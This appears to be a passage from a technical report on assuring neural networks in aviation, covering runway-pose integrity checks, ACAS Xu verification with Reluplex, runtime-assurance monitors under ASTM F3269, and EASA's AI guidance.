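More recent work has concentrated on the weakness that the Daedalean study exposed, which is that a network can be wrong while its stated uncertainty is low. Romeo Valentin, who co-wrote the FAA study, has continued this work at Stanford University. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (2024) compares three ways of calculating an aircraft's position, and the uncertainty in that position, from uncertain estimates of where the runway corners are in an image. In 2025, Valentin and colleagues presented a landing system that added a check borrowed from satellite navigation, called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM). A GPS receiver often picks up more satellites than it needs to work out its position, so it can test whether the measurements agree.

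Runway corners allow a similar test. Four corners have eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two numbers for checking. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit all eight coordinates, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares those points with where the network put them.

The check divides each difference by its expected error, then squares the results and adds them up. If nothing is wrong, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*n* − 6 degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of corners or other reference points. For four corners, the chance that the sum exceeds a limit *t* is e^(−*t*/2), so a limit of 13.8 would reject one good image in 1,000. At six images per second, that is a false alarm about every three minutes. Raising the limit to 27.6 reduces false alarms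 to one in a million images but lets larger faults go undetected.

Daedalean's runway extractor could not use this consistency test on its own output, because it produced only six numbers to solve for six unknowns, which left no spare measurements to compare. Even with spare measurements, the test misses some faults. For example, if the network marks the four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the corners fit together perfectly, and the software calculates an accurate position relative to the wrong runway.

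*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) describes how to calculate a protection level, a limit on the position error that holds with a specified probability even when a test for faults has missed one. The software compares the protection level with the alert limit, the largest error that is still safe. If the protection level is higher, the system reports that it is unavailable and the crew relies on other instruments.

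The protection level is the smallest ℓ for which

Σ P(fault) × P(error > ℓ and the test passes | fault) ≤ allowed risk

The sum covers a fixed list of possible faults, including the case of no fault. Part of the allowed risk is set aside for rare combinations that are not on the list. Suppose the allowed risk is one in ten million, and the only fault that matters is one misplaced corner, which occurs in one image in 1,000. Then ℓ must be large enough that, when a corner is misplaced, an undetected error exceeds ℓ in at most one case in 10,000.

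The list is essential because, as Beyer Bruvik and colleagues explain, the protection level would be infinite if every combination of faults were possible. Some combinations shift the position without affecting the fit. The method also requires the probability of each fault. For a network, that probability has to come from test images, so the difficulty with unfamiliar runways applies here too. The researchers demonstrated the method on an example runway, but it still needs flight data to support it.

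Accurate uncertainty estimates matter even more when an aircraft combines the camera with other sensors. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) presents a way to add these estimates to an already trained image network so that a Kalman filter can use them. The filter weights each measurement by one divided by its variance, so a camera estimate with a stated error of 2 metres counts 25 times as much as a GPS position with a stated error of 10 metres. If the camera's real error is 50 metres, the combined position will be far from the true one. The method's uncertainty estimates were better calibrated for runways than for more varied scenes, because the range of views during a landing approach is limited.

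Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, used the geometry of the camera to design networks whose position errors have mathematically certified limits. They tested the networks on data from event-based cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of ordinary images. The limits depend on how well the geometric model describes what a real camera records.

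## When can a network's behaviour be proved?

Mathematical proofs such as Santa Cruz and Shoukry's cover every input in a stated range, which testing cannot do. Much of the research on such proofs concerns ACAS Xu, a system without a camera that tells a drone when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its networks are small, and engineers already knew what most of their outputs should be.

### Why engineers replaced a table with 45 networks

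ACAS Xu is one of a family of systems designed to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance equipment on today's large airliners. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a game of chance with penalties for near collisions and needless alerts, then used a computer to produce a table of the best advice for each situation. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For each combination, the table scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

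The first version of the table needed hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries left 120 million situations with five scores each, or just over two gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain that this was still too much for certified avionics computers, which could probably hold less than 120 megabytes, and that certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of situations. A single neural network with about 600,000 weights took up 2.4 megabytes and differed in only 2%, but it ran 50 times slower than a table lookup, which was too slow for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders every second.

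The researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each situation needs only one of them, so the delay disappeared. In ten million simulated encounters, there were 1.451 near collisions per 10,000 with the final networks and 1.472 with the table. This difference is too small to show that the networks are safer, and the networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

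### What a provable property looks like

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of an early version of these networks. Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights. A property consists of a range of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. The third one, in plain words, is that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not output "clear of conflict" (COC). The lowest score wins in these networks, so in symbols the property is:

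for all inputs with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

min(s_WL, s_WR, s_SL, s_SR) < s_COC

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ and ψ are the intruder's direction and heading in radians, and the two *v*s are speeds in feet per second. The *s*s are the scores for weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right and clear of conflict.

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, searches for an input that violates the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the range. If it finds one, the engineers have a specific failure to investigate.

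### How Reluplex searches

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, *z*) for an input *z*, makes it hard to prove how these networks behave. Their other operations are addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, which a standard procedure called the simplex method handles well. Each ReLU adds two possible linear cases, active (*z* ≥ 0 and the output is *z*) and inactive (*z* ≤ 0 and the output is 0). With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to check one by one.

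An invented network with two units shows how to avoid most of this work. Its input *x* is the sideways distance to an intruder in thousands of feet, negative to the left and positive to the right. It computes

*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, −*x*), *y* = 3 − *a* − *b*

and an alert sounds when *y* > 0. The property to prove is that the alert sounds whenever −2 ≤ *x* ≤ 2.

A quick estimate fails. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 2, so *y* could apparently be as low as 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. But *a* and *b* can never both be 2, and splitting the first unit into its two cases takes account of that:

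- If the first unit is active, then *x* ≥ 0 and *a* = *x*. The second unit's input is then zero or negative, so *b* = 0 and *y* = 3 − *x*, which is at least 1.
- If the first unit is inactive, then *x* ≤ 0 and *a* = 0. The second unit's output is −*x*, so *y* = 3 + *x*, which is again at least 1.

The alert always sounds, and one split was enough to settle both units.

Now suppose that training had ended with *y* = 3 − *a* − 2*b*. Tests at *x* = −1, 0, 1 and 2 give 1, 3, 2 and 1, so they all pass, and they have switched both units on and off. Reluplex would search for an input with *y* ≤ 0 roughly like this:

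1. Start with *x*, *a* and *b* at 0, which makes *y* = 3. That is too high.
2. Bring *y* down to 0 by raising *b* to 1.5, ignoring for the moment that *b* has to equal max(0, −*x*).
3. Repair the second unit by setting *x* to −1.5.
4. Check the first unit. Its output should be max(0, −1.5) = 0, and it is.

The alert fails at *x* = −1.5, and the search found this without splitting any units. The main idea of Reluplex is to let units be inconsistent temporarily. It splits a unit only after repairing it several times (five, in the experiments). Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often narrowed the possible values enough to settle all the others.

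No such method can work quickly on every network unless 3-SAT, a famous problem in computer science, can also be solved quickly. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is satisfied if at least one of its three conditions holds. Katz and colleagues show how to turn any such list into a network, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − *p* − *q* − *r*) is 1 if at least one of *p*, *q* and *r* is 1, and 0 otherwise, so one ReLU can represent one clause. If a clause contains "not *p*", the network uses 1 − *p* in place of *p*. The network then adds up the outputs for all *n* clauses, and the total can reach *n* only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

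A fast method for finding inputs that break a property in any network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do. Checking a proposed violation is easy because it only requires running the network on that input. Together, these two facts make the problem NP-complete. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to check.

### What Katz and colleagues proved and refuted

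Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, the slowest in 93 seconds. Two widely used general-purpose solvers solved none of them within four hours, and the best of the other solvers solved three. Reluplex took much longer on the ten real properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the COC score stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
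| 2. Same conditions: COC never has the worst score | 36 | Refuted for 35, proved for 1 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not COC | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not COC | 42 | Proved | 3 |
| 5. Near intruder coming from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: COC | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
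| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder, another network: COC | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Only one of the two refutations exposed a fault in a network. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the requirement was wrong.

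Later programs filled some gaps. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) reports an input that breaks property 7, and reports that property 3 fails on three of the 45 networks, which must be the three that Katz and colleagues left out. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports violations on two of them. Those three networks handle cases where the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or more, so flying straight on may well be right.

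Katz and colleagues also proved local robustness at particular inputs. A network is δ-locally robust at an input **x** if it gives the same advisory for every **x′** whose values each differ from those in **x** by at most δ. At one of the five points they tried, the network was robust for a δ of 0.025 but not for 0.05. At another, the proof for a δ of 0.1 took four hours. A network can be locally robust at a point and still give the wrong advice there.

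### What the proofs left out

Proofs cover only the properties that somebody wrote down. Property 3 applies to about one part in 40 million of the range of inputs, calculated by multiplying the shares of each input's range that it covers. Property 7, the one Reluplex could not settle, applies to the whole input range of its network.

These properties also do not guarantee that aircraft will avoid collisions. Under property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second, and a drone turning at 3° per second will have moved only about 20 feet sideways. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, rightly call such properties "sanity checks".

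Rounding is a smaller problem. The mathematics assumes exact numbers, but Reluplex uses rounded ones because exact arithmetic is too slow. Katz and colleagues regularly measured and corrected the accumulated error, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. The aircraft's processor will also round differently, so a proof needs some margin for error. The first two-unit network has one because *y* is always at least 1, and the alert still sounds if rounding shifts the output by 0.01.

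### Following both aircraft through time

Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond to them. Proofs about this are called closed-loop, because each turn changes the next input to the network. Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents, and checked them as follows:

1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells.
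2. Use a verification program to list every advisory that the networks could give in each cell.
3. Work out which cells the aircraft could be in one second later.
4. Repeat until a near collision becomes possible or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing without including a near collision, the system is safe indefinitely under the assumptions. Both systems passed. Checking the one for turns took 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, even though both aircraft flew at fixed speeds.

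The proofs depend heavily on their assumptions. The vertical system could be proved safe when accelerations varied by 5 feet per second squared from the expected values, but not when they varied by 6. With a three-second pilot delay, it could keep reversing its advice until a near collision became possible, so the researchers had to add a rule against repeated reversals. The turning system failed the check when they allowed position errors of 5%. A failed check does not prove that a collision can happen, because the method deliberately overestimates where the aircraft could go.

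Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near collisions to find encounters that would lead to them. They studied the 45 networks that Katz and colleagues had used, and generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the networks' advice and an intruder that flies straight. To make the search manageable, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. Then they replayed each dangerous encounter without rounding.

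They usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one failure, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice changed from weak left to strong right seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180° to 180°. These angles represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

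Simulation would probably have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. A batch averaged about 17 near collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their vertical separation changed, so most batches of the second kind would have contained none. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but few drones reach that speed, which is around the speed of sound. The networks were an early prototype, and the result does not show whether the original table would have done better.

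### Keeping the table where the network fails

Another response is to use a network only where it has passed a check. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* describes a hybrid of this kind for aircraft at the same altitude and fixed speeds. Its designers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes with table entries at the corners. A network passes in a box if it can give only advisories that the table also gives there. A fast, approximate program settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers took two to three days on the rest. In flight, the system uses the table in any box where the network failed the check.

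For the networks that Katz and colleagues had studied, the list of failed boxes took up 974 kilobytes. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,000 boxes, or 13% of the total.

Christensen and colleagues built on this idea with the exception tables described earlier, and released the first public implementation. Their check covers only the points in the table. The boxes also cover the space between those points, but require much more computing. In both designs, the safety argument depends on the table, which engineers still have to justify by other means.

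A network may not be needed if the only aim is to save memory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) instead uses a compact way of storing logical rules. If such a method reproduced the table exactly in little enough memory, there would be no learned behaviour to verify.

### What EASA and Collins Aerospace tried

EASA investigated formal methods like these with the avionics maker Collins Aerospace in a project called ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"). Like the Daedalean projects, it was an Innovation Partnership Contract. The partners published the results in April 2023, and EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises them.

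The use case was a deep network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last, so that mechanics on the ground can plan maintenance. There is no table of correct answers for this, but engineers can still state some requirements. For example, a tiny change in the sensor readings should not change the estimate by months:

if |**x** − **x′**| ≤ δ, then |*f*(**x**) − *f*(**x′**)| ≤ ε

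The partners showed that formal methods, supported by statistics, could help check the quality of the data and whether the network was stable, robust and behaving as intended. They linked these checks to objectives in EASA's guidance but did not recommend particular tools.

The project gives developers a reason to include proofs in their evidence, but it is a modest test because the network's output goes to a maintenance team and does not steer an aircraft. EASA also concluded that the tools had to be able to handle larger networks and more inputs, and it referred the question to MLEAP.

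### How large a network can be

The difficulty of a proof depends mostly on how many units can be active for some inputs in the range and inactive for others, so no single number of weights marks the limit. If *x* in the two-unit network could only lie between 1 and 2, neither unit could switch, and the proof would not need to be split into cases. This is why current tools can prove local robustness for some image networks with millions of weights, but only for slight changes to individual pictures.

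Proofs that cover a whole operating range are still mostly limited to small networks. The 2026 work on decision diagrams used the 45 networks of 300 units each for comparison. *Conv-Reluplex* (November 2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which developers often use for images, but representing such a network does not make it practical to prove something about every image it could receive.

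Rounding the inputs avoids the limit on network size. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding every input to a grid, both in operation and during the check, so that engineers can run the network on every grid point. The number of points grows with the number of inputs and doesn't depend on how many weights the network has. Five inputs with 100 values each give ten billion points, which is feasible, but one of the colour tiles in Daedalean's traffic detector has 786,432 inputs, too many to check this way.

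### Known functions and camera images

ACAS Xu's networks differ from a camera system's in their number of inputs and also in that they approximate a known function. Engineers can therefore look up or calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output. The same is true of a network that replaces another existing calculation, such as the recommended cruise level for a flight.

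For such networks, engineers can prove a limit on the error for unseen inputs, without the statistical confidence levels in LM-04. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a method of this kind developed at Collins Aerospace. A simple calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose the network and the known function differ by at most 0.1 at every point on a grid, neither changes by more than 2 for each unit of input, and every input is within 0.01 of a grid point. Each can then change by at most 0.02 between an input and its nearest grid point, so the two never differ by more than 0.14.

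Sudden jumps in the function spoil the calculation. The ACAS Xu table had one, caused by a penalty for ending an alert too early. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and applied it afterwards with ordinary code, which made the rest of the table easier for the networks to learn.

No such function exists for a camera, so nobody can state the full property that a runway detector ought to have. Developers can prove parts of it, such as that the left edge of the detected runway is never to the right of the right edge, or that changing each pixel slightly moves the outline by at most a few pixels. Both properties could hold even if the network had outlined a river instead of a runway. Stronger proofs, like those of Santa Cruz and Shoukry, rely on a geometric model that may leave out trees, glare or worn paint. Developers still need pictures of real runways to find out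 how often these cause the network to make errors.

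## Can monitors and backups make up for a weakly assured network?

Since neither tests nor proofs can show that a camera network is reliable enough for the most critical functions, many engineers accept that it will sometimes be wrong and try to prevent its mistakes from affecting the controls. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the network during flight, and a switch transfers control to a simpler backup when the monitor detects a problem. Developers build the monitor, the switch and the backup to the usual standards, while the network may have little or no assurance.

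### How the switch works

The best-known standard for this design is F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM, a US standards organisation, published the first edition in 2017. It wrote the standard for drones, though parts may suit crewed aircraft too. The network is an example of what the standard calls a complex function, meaning anything that has not gone through accepted assurance practices such as DO-178C. The system works like this:

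1. An input manager checks the sensor data. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400°, and compares measurements that ought to agree.
2. The network calculates its output, say a steering command.
3. The monitor compares the command, or the aircraft's behaviour, with a limit.
4. Within the limit, the switch passes on the network's command. Beyond it, the switch passes on the backup's command instead.
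5. Once the aircraft is safely back within the limit, the monitor can return control to the network.

The designers need two limits, an outer one that the aircraft must never cross and an inner one that triggers the switch to the backup. Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 15 metres of the centreline and is drifting sideways at 2 metres per second. Detection and switching take one second, during which the aircraft drifts 2 metres. The backup then takes three seconds to stop the drift, during which the aircraft moves another 3 metres at an average of 1 metre per second. The monitor must therefore trigger the switch when the aircraft is no more than 10 metres from the centreline.

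One of ASTM's examples is a system that keeps US Air Force F-16s from flying into the ground. Here the complex function is the human pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, performs a recovery manoeuvre, and hands back control once the flight path is clear of the terrain. This case is unusually favourable because maps show where the ground is, the aircraft's position and speed show when a crash is imminent, and climbing nearly always helps.

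The protection works only in conditions where the monitor can detect trouble and a backup can deal with it. ASTM requires designers to work out both sets of conditions and to use the system only where they overlap. If the monitor works in 95% of the intended conditions and the backup in 90%, the overlap could be as small as 85%.

Runtime assurance could also make retraining easier. ASTM expects developers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This expectation is reasonable only if the monitor catches the new version's mistakes as reliably as it caught the old one's.

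### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitors check whether an output is plausible. They would flag an error if the calculated position of a runway jumped by 200 metres between two images, but they would miss a false position that drifted away slowly.

Other monitors check for unfamiliar inputs, which engineers call out-of-distribution. Some measure an image's brightness, contrast and texture. Others use an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. It usually rebuilds familiar images well, so a poor copy suggests the image is unlike the training data.

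EASA and Daedalean explain in CoDANN II why neither method can give a definite answer. Unusual measurements are evidence of an unusual image, but an image with ordinary brightness and contrast may still show something the network has never encountered. Normalising the images can also hide a problem, because a very dark picture will pass the brightness check once the software has brightened it, even though it may contain less detail than a picture taken in daylight. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss some errors, because networks also misread familiar images.

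Comparing the network's output with a separate sensor's avoids some of these problems. CoDANN II describes a taxiing system that Darren Cofer and colleagues published in 2020. A network locates the runway centreline, and any of three monitors can stop the aircraft. One uses GPS and inertial navigation to detect that the aircraft has strayed too far. Another compares the network's output with that of conventional vision software. The third is an autoencoder, which Cofer and colleagues did not trust enough to rely on for safety.

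The GPS check works because a monitor can be less precise than the network. A GPS position that is off by five metres is a poor guide to the centreline but can still show that the aircraft is about to leave a wide runway. This check would not always be available for Daedalean's landing aid, because the aid was a possible backup for GPS.

### When the network and the monitor fail together

Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 landings, and the monitor misses one of those errors in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an undetected error occurs once in a million landings (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), so two mediocre components appear to make a very good system.

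Now suppose that a tenth of the network's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as low sun shining into a camera they share. The rate becomes

1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/10,000

which is a hundred times worse. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. The table shows how often an error gets through for different shares of common-cause errors. The last column has a monitor that is a thousand times better at catching the remaining errors.

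| Share of network errors that also blind the monitor | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 landing in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

Once 1% of the errors have a cause common to the network and its monitor, a better monitor hardly helps. It makes more sense to give the monitor a different sensor, power supply and method from the network's. If the monitor is itself a network, it should also have different training data.

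It is difficult to show that the share is small. By the same rule as for failure-free tests, a developer who wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of errors blind the monitor needs about 300 network errors, all of them caught. At one error per 1,000 landings, that takes 300,000 landings. Engineers can provoke errors in a simulator instead, but then the result depends on which errors they thought to provoke. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) write in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* that runtime monitoring and similar techniques have had some effect, but that their success is difficult to assess properly.

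False alarms also add to the risk. If the monitor wrongly rejects the network's output in one landing out of 100, and the backup fails once in 10,000 uses, false alarms alone cause one failure in a million landings, as many as undetected errors cause in the ordinary monitor's best case. With a stricter threshold, the monitor catches more errors but the aircraft relies on the backup more often, so ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate.

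### Functions with nothing to switch to

According to AVSI, the AFE 87 project examined whether such monitors could work for all machine learning applications, including very complex ones, and under what conditions they could not. The answer depends largely on the backup.

Some functions have an easy backup. If a network only recommends a cruising altitude, the crew can ignore it and choose their own. If a landing aid shows guidance to a pilot who can see the runway, the system can remove the guidance and let the pilot continue by eye. A taxiing aircraft can brake, although EASA and Daedalean point out that a runway may not be a safe place to stop.

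Traffic detection is harder to monitor because when a detector misses another aircraft, its output is the same as for an empty sky. A monitor can detect the mistake only if it can find aircraft by some other means, and then it has to be about as capable as the detector. Radio-based equipment cannot find aircraft that have no transmitters. When a pilot is on board, the backup is the pilot watching for other aircraft.

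Without a pilot, some functions have no obvious backup. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), which GE researchers wrote for the FAA, studies a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. In its hazard assessment, losing the steering and steering wrongly are both catastrophic. A monitor that only replaces a wrong output with no output would therefore leave the hazard just as severe.

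The design has three cameras, each with a network and a filter that rejects unfamiliar images. The flight management system compares the three outputs and must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. At six cycles per second, this would take about 1.7 seconds, during which an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second travels 100 metres. In the version without a human supervisor, the announcement does nothing by itself to keep the aircraft on the runway.

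The three units also share causes of failure. In fog, the filters might reject the images from all three cameras at once. The example network, trained on simulated images, had a mean squared error four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions, so all three copies would be least accurate at the same time. Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a simple notional example, and they assumed the highest assurance level to test their safety arguments, so the design is not a product proposal.

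Regulators are likely to see more such cases. The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's guidance extends to AI Level 3, which includes operations where the human is remote or absent.

### How much credit the design earns

Under ARP4754, one of two independent parts may qualify for a lower assurance level if both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of runtime assurance want to apply similar reasoning to a network paired with a monitor and backup. The guidance system of an aircraft that lands itself needs assurance level A, and EASA does not yet accept learned components at A or B. A landing network could therefore be approved only if the monitor and backup reduced its required assurance level to C.

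ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance during design. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) examined the idea for NASA. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that a learned component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture ensures they don't affect safety. That is true only if the monitor detects every dangerous surprise in time and the backup can handle it. ASTM is more careful, and tells designers not to substitute runtime assurance for good design of the complex function.

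EASA and Daedalean rejected the idea as a general solution in 2021. EASA did not recognise the 2017 edition of F3269 as a means of compliance, and CoDANN II gives several reasons for doubting the approach:

- Finding a safe state to switch to may be the hardest part of the whole operation.
- A monitor good enough to recognise danger may be as complex as the network, in which case the effort would be better spent on the network.
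- The switch adds interactions that are hard to analyse and could make the system less safe.
- Even a perfect monitor only detects failures. It does not make the network do its job.

CoDANN II concludes that the network, its tracking software and its detector of unfamiliar inputs need a high assurance level, and that adding an F3269-style system cannot lower that level. It leaves open whether future work could justify some credit for such a system. Daedalean had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it was trying to sell networks with strong assurance of their own. Still, the objections about backups and complex monitors are sound for traffic detection and unpiloted landing. They are much weaker for taxiing or altitude advice, where a simple backup exists, so refusing credit in every case seems too strict. The 2021 edition of F3269 also partly addresses the concern about switching,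 because it requires designers to account for delays and prevent harmful jolts when control is transferred.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a component's assurance level to be reduced simply because the component is part of a larger system. An applicant might still get credit for a monitor it has shown to be independent, but it cannot assume so. The FAA took the same position on its first neural network project, the cruise-altitude adviser from Collins. That is a weak precedent for landing systems, because the adviser was already at assurance level D and a reduction would have made little difference. An FAA employee also co-wrote the paper in which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explained the reasoning behind the revision of F3269, but that does not commit the agency to accepting the standard for a particular aircraft.

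The disagreement is therefore mainly between the regulators and the supporters of runtime assurance, and research for the FAA has not settled it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA-funded study, assessed runtime assurance together with contingency management (planning what the aircraft should do after a failure, such as diverting or landing early). It found that developers need better ways to manage the uncertainty in their models. It recommended new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. The work ended in September 2024, but the report was not published until June 2026. A month later, Paul and colleagues still listed as open questions how to detect a network's failures robustly at runtime and how to define an abnormal image well enough to design a filter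 for it.

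## What does EASA ask of applicants, and what does it refuse?

EASA has published many positions since 2020, including its refusal to lower an assurance level just because a monitor is present. The documents that set out these positions are not binding, but EASA also decides on applications, so they are the best guide to what a European approval would require.

### Two roadmaps and three concept papers

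A task force that EASA set up in 2018 produced the agency's first AI roadmap in February 2020. *Certification of AI systems by 2025* (Lopez, 2021) describes the roadmap's four "building blocks", the areas in which EASA intended to write guidance. EASA published the guidance in concept papers, which list the objectives it expects to set for applicants.

| Document | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
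| Roadmap 1.0 | February 2020 | AI Levels 1 to 3, four building blocks, a first timetable |
| Concept Paper Issue 01 | December 2021 | Objectives for AI Level 1 |
| Roadmap 2.0 | May 2023 | Symbolic and hybrid AI, a plan for rules, a new timetable |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Objectives for AI Level 2, first objectives for learning without labelled examples |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | AI Level 3, reinforcement learning, symbolic AI |

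Symbolic AI works from facts and rules that people have written down, as in an expert system. EASA at first concentrated on machine learning, but its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) explains that some applicants were turning back to these older methods because of aviation's safety standards. This suggests that some companies found a trained network too hard to justify.

In reinforcement learning, a program practises a task and receives rewards for good results. It has no fixed set of labelled examples for a reviewer to inspect, which means much of the guidance on data needs rethinking. EASA describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap.

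### Who decides and who acts

AI Levels depend on how much authority the human keeps. In Issue 02, EASA divides each of the three in two:

| AI Level | What the system does | Aviation example | Human authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Display that points out other aircraft | Full |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Assistant that suggests where to divert | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the pilot's direction | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for its approach | Full |
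| 2B | Decides and acts as part of a team | Virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with one pilot | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human who can step in after an alert | Drone fleet with one supervisor on the ground | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | Fully autonomous flight | None |

The difference between 2A and 2B is the least obvious. At 2A ("cooperation"), the system works towards the pilot's goal by performing tasks its designers fixed in advance. At 2B ("collaboration"), the pilot and system share a goal and can redistribute tasks during the flight. In EASA's example of a descent, the system manages the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude, but they could divide the tasks differently in a later phase of the flight.

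An applicant has to classify the system by the most advanced thing it can do, and choose the higher AI Level when in doubt. The classification does not change during flight. A company therefore can't have a virtual co-pilot classified as AI Level 1 by promising that crews will mostly use it for advice.

EASA is still changing its scale of AI levels. In the 2023 roadmap, it separated Level 3A from 3B by whether a human could override the system, but in Issue 02 it separates them by whether a human is involved at all. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA also listed an AI Level 0, for automated analysis that has no direct user and no link to a decision.

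The assurance level, not the AI Level, measures danger. A landing aid that only shows guidance is at AI Level 1 but still needs assurance level C. A system that dimmed the cabin lights by itself might be at AI Level 2 and need much less evidence. EASA uses both scales to decide which objectives apply.

### The four building blocks

Every applicant has to complete all of the first building block, trustworthiness analysis. It starts with a description of who will use the system, for which tasks, and what happens when it performs poorly. The applicant then classifies the system and assesses its safety, security and ethics. EASA expects the risk to be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system. This test is clear for a network that replaces a lookup table, but less clear for a camera system with no conventional predecessor.

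The security assessment covers threats that ordinary avionics do not face. An attacker might slightly change an input to cause a large error (evasion), tamper with the training data (poisoning), or feed the network carefully chosen inputs to learn how to attack it (an oracle attack). EASA warns that no recognised protection works in every case, so the system should also fail safely when an attack succeeds.

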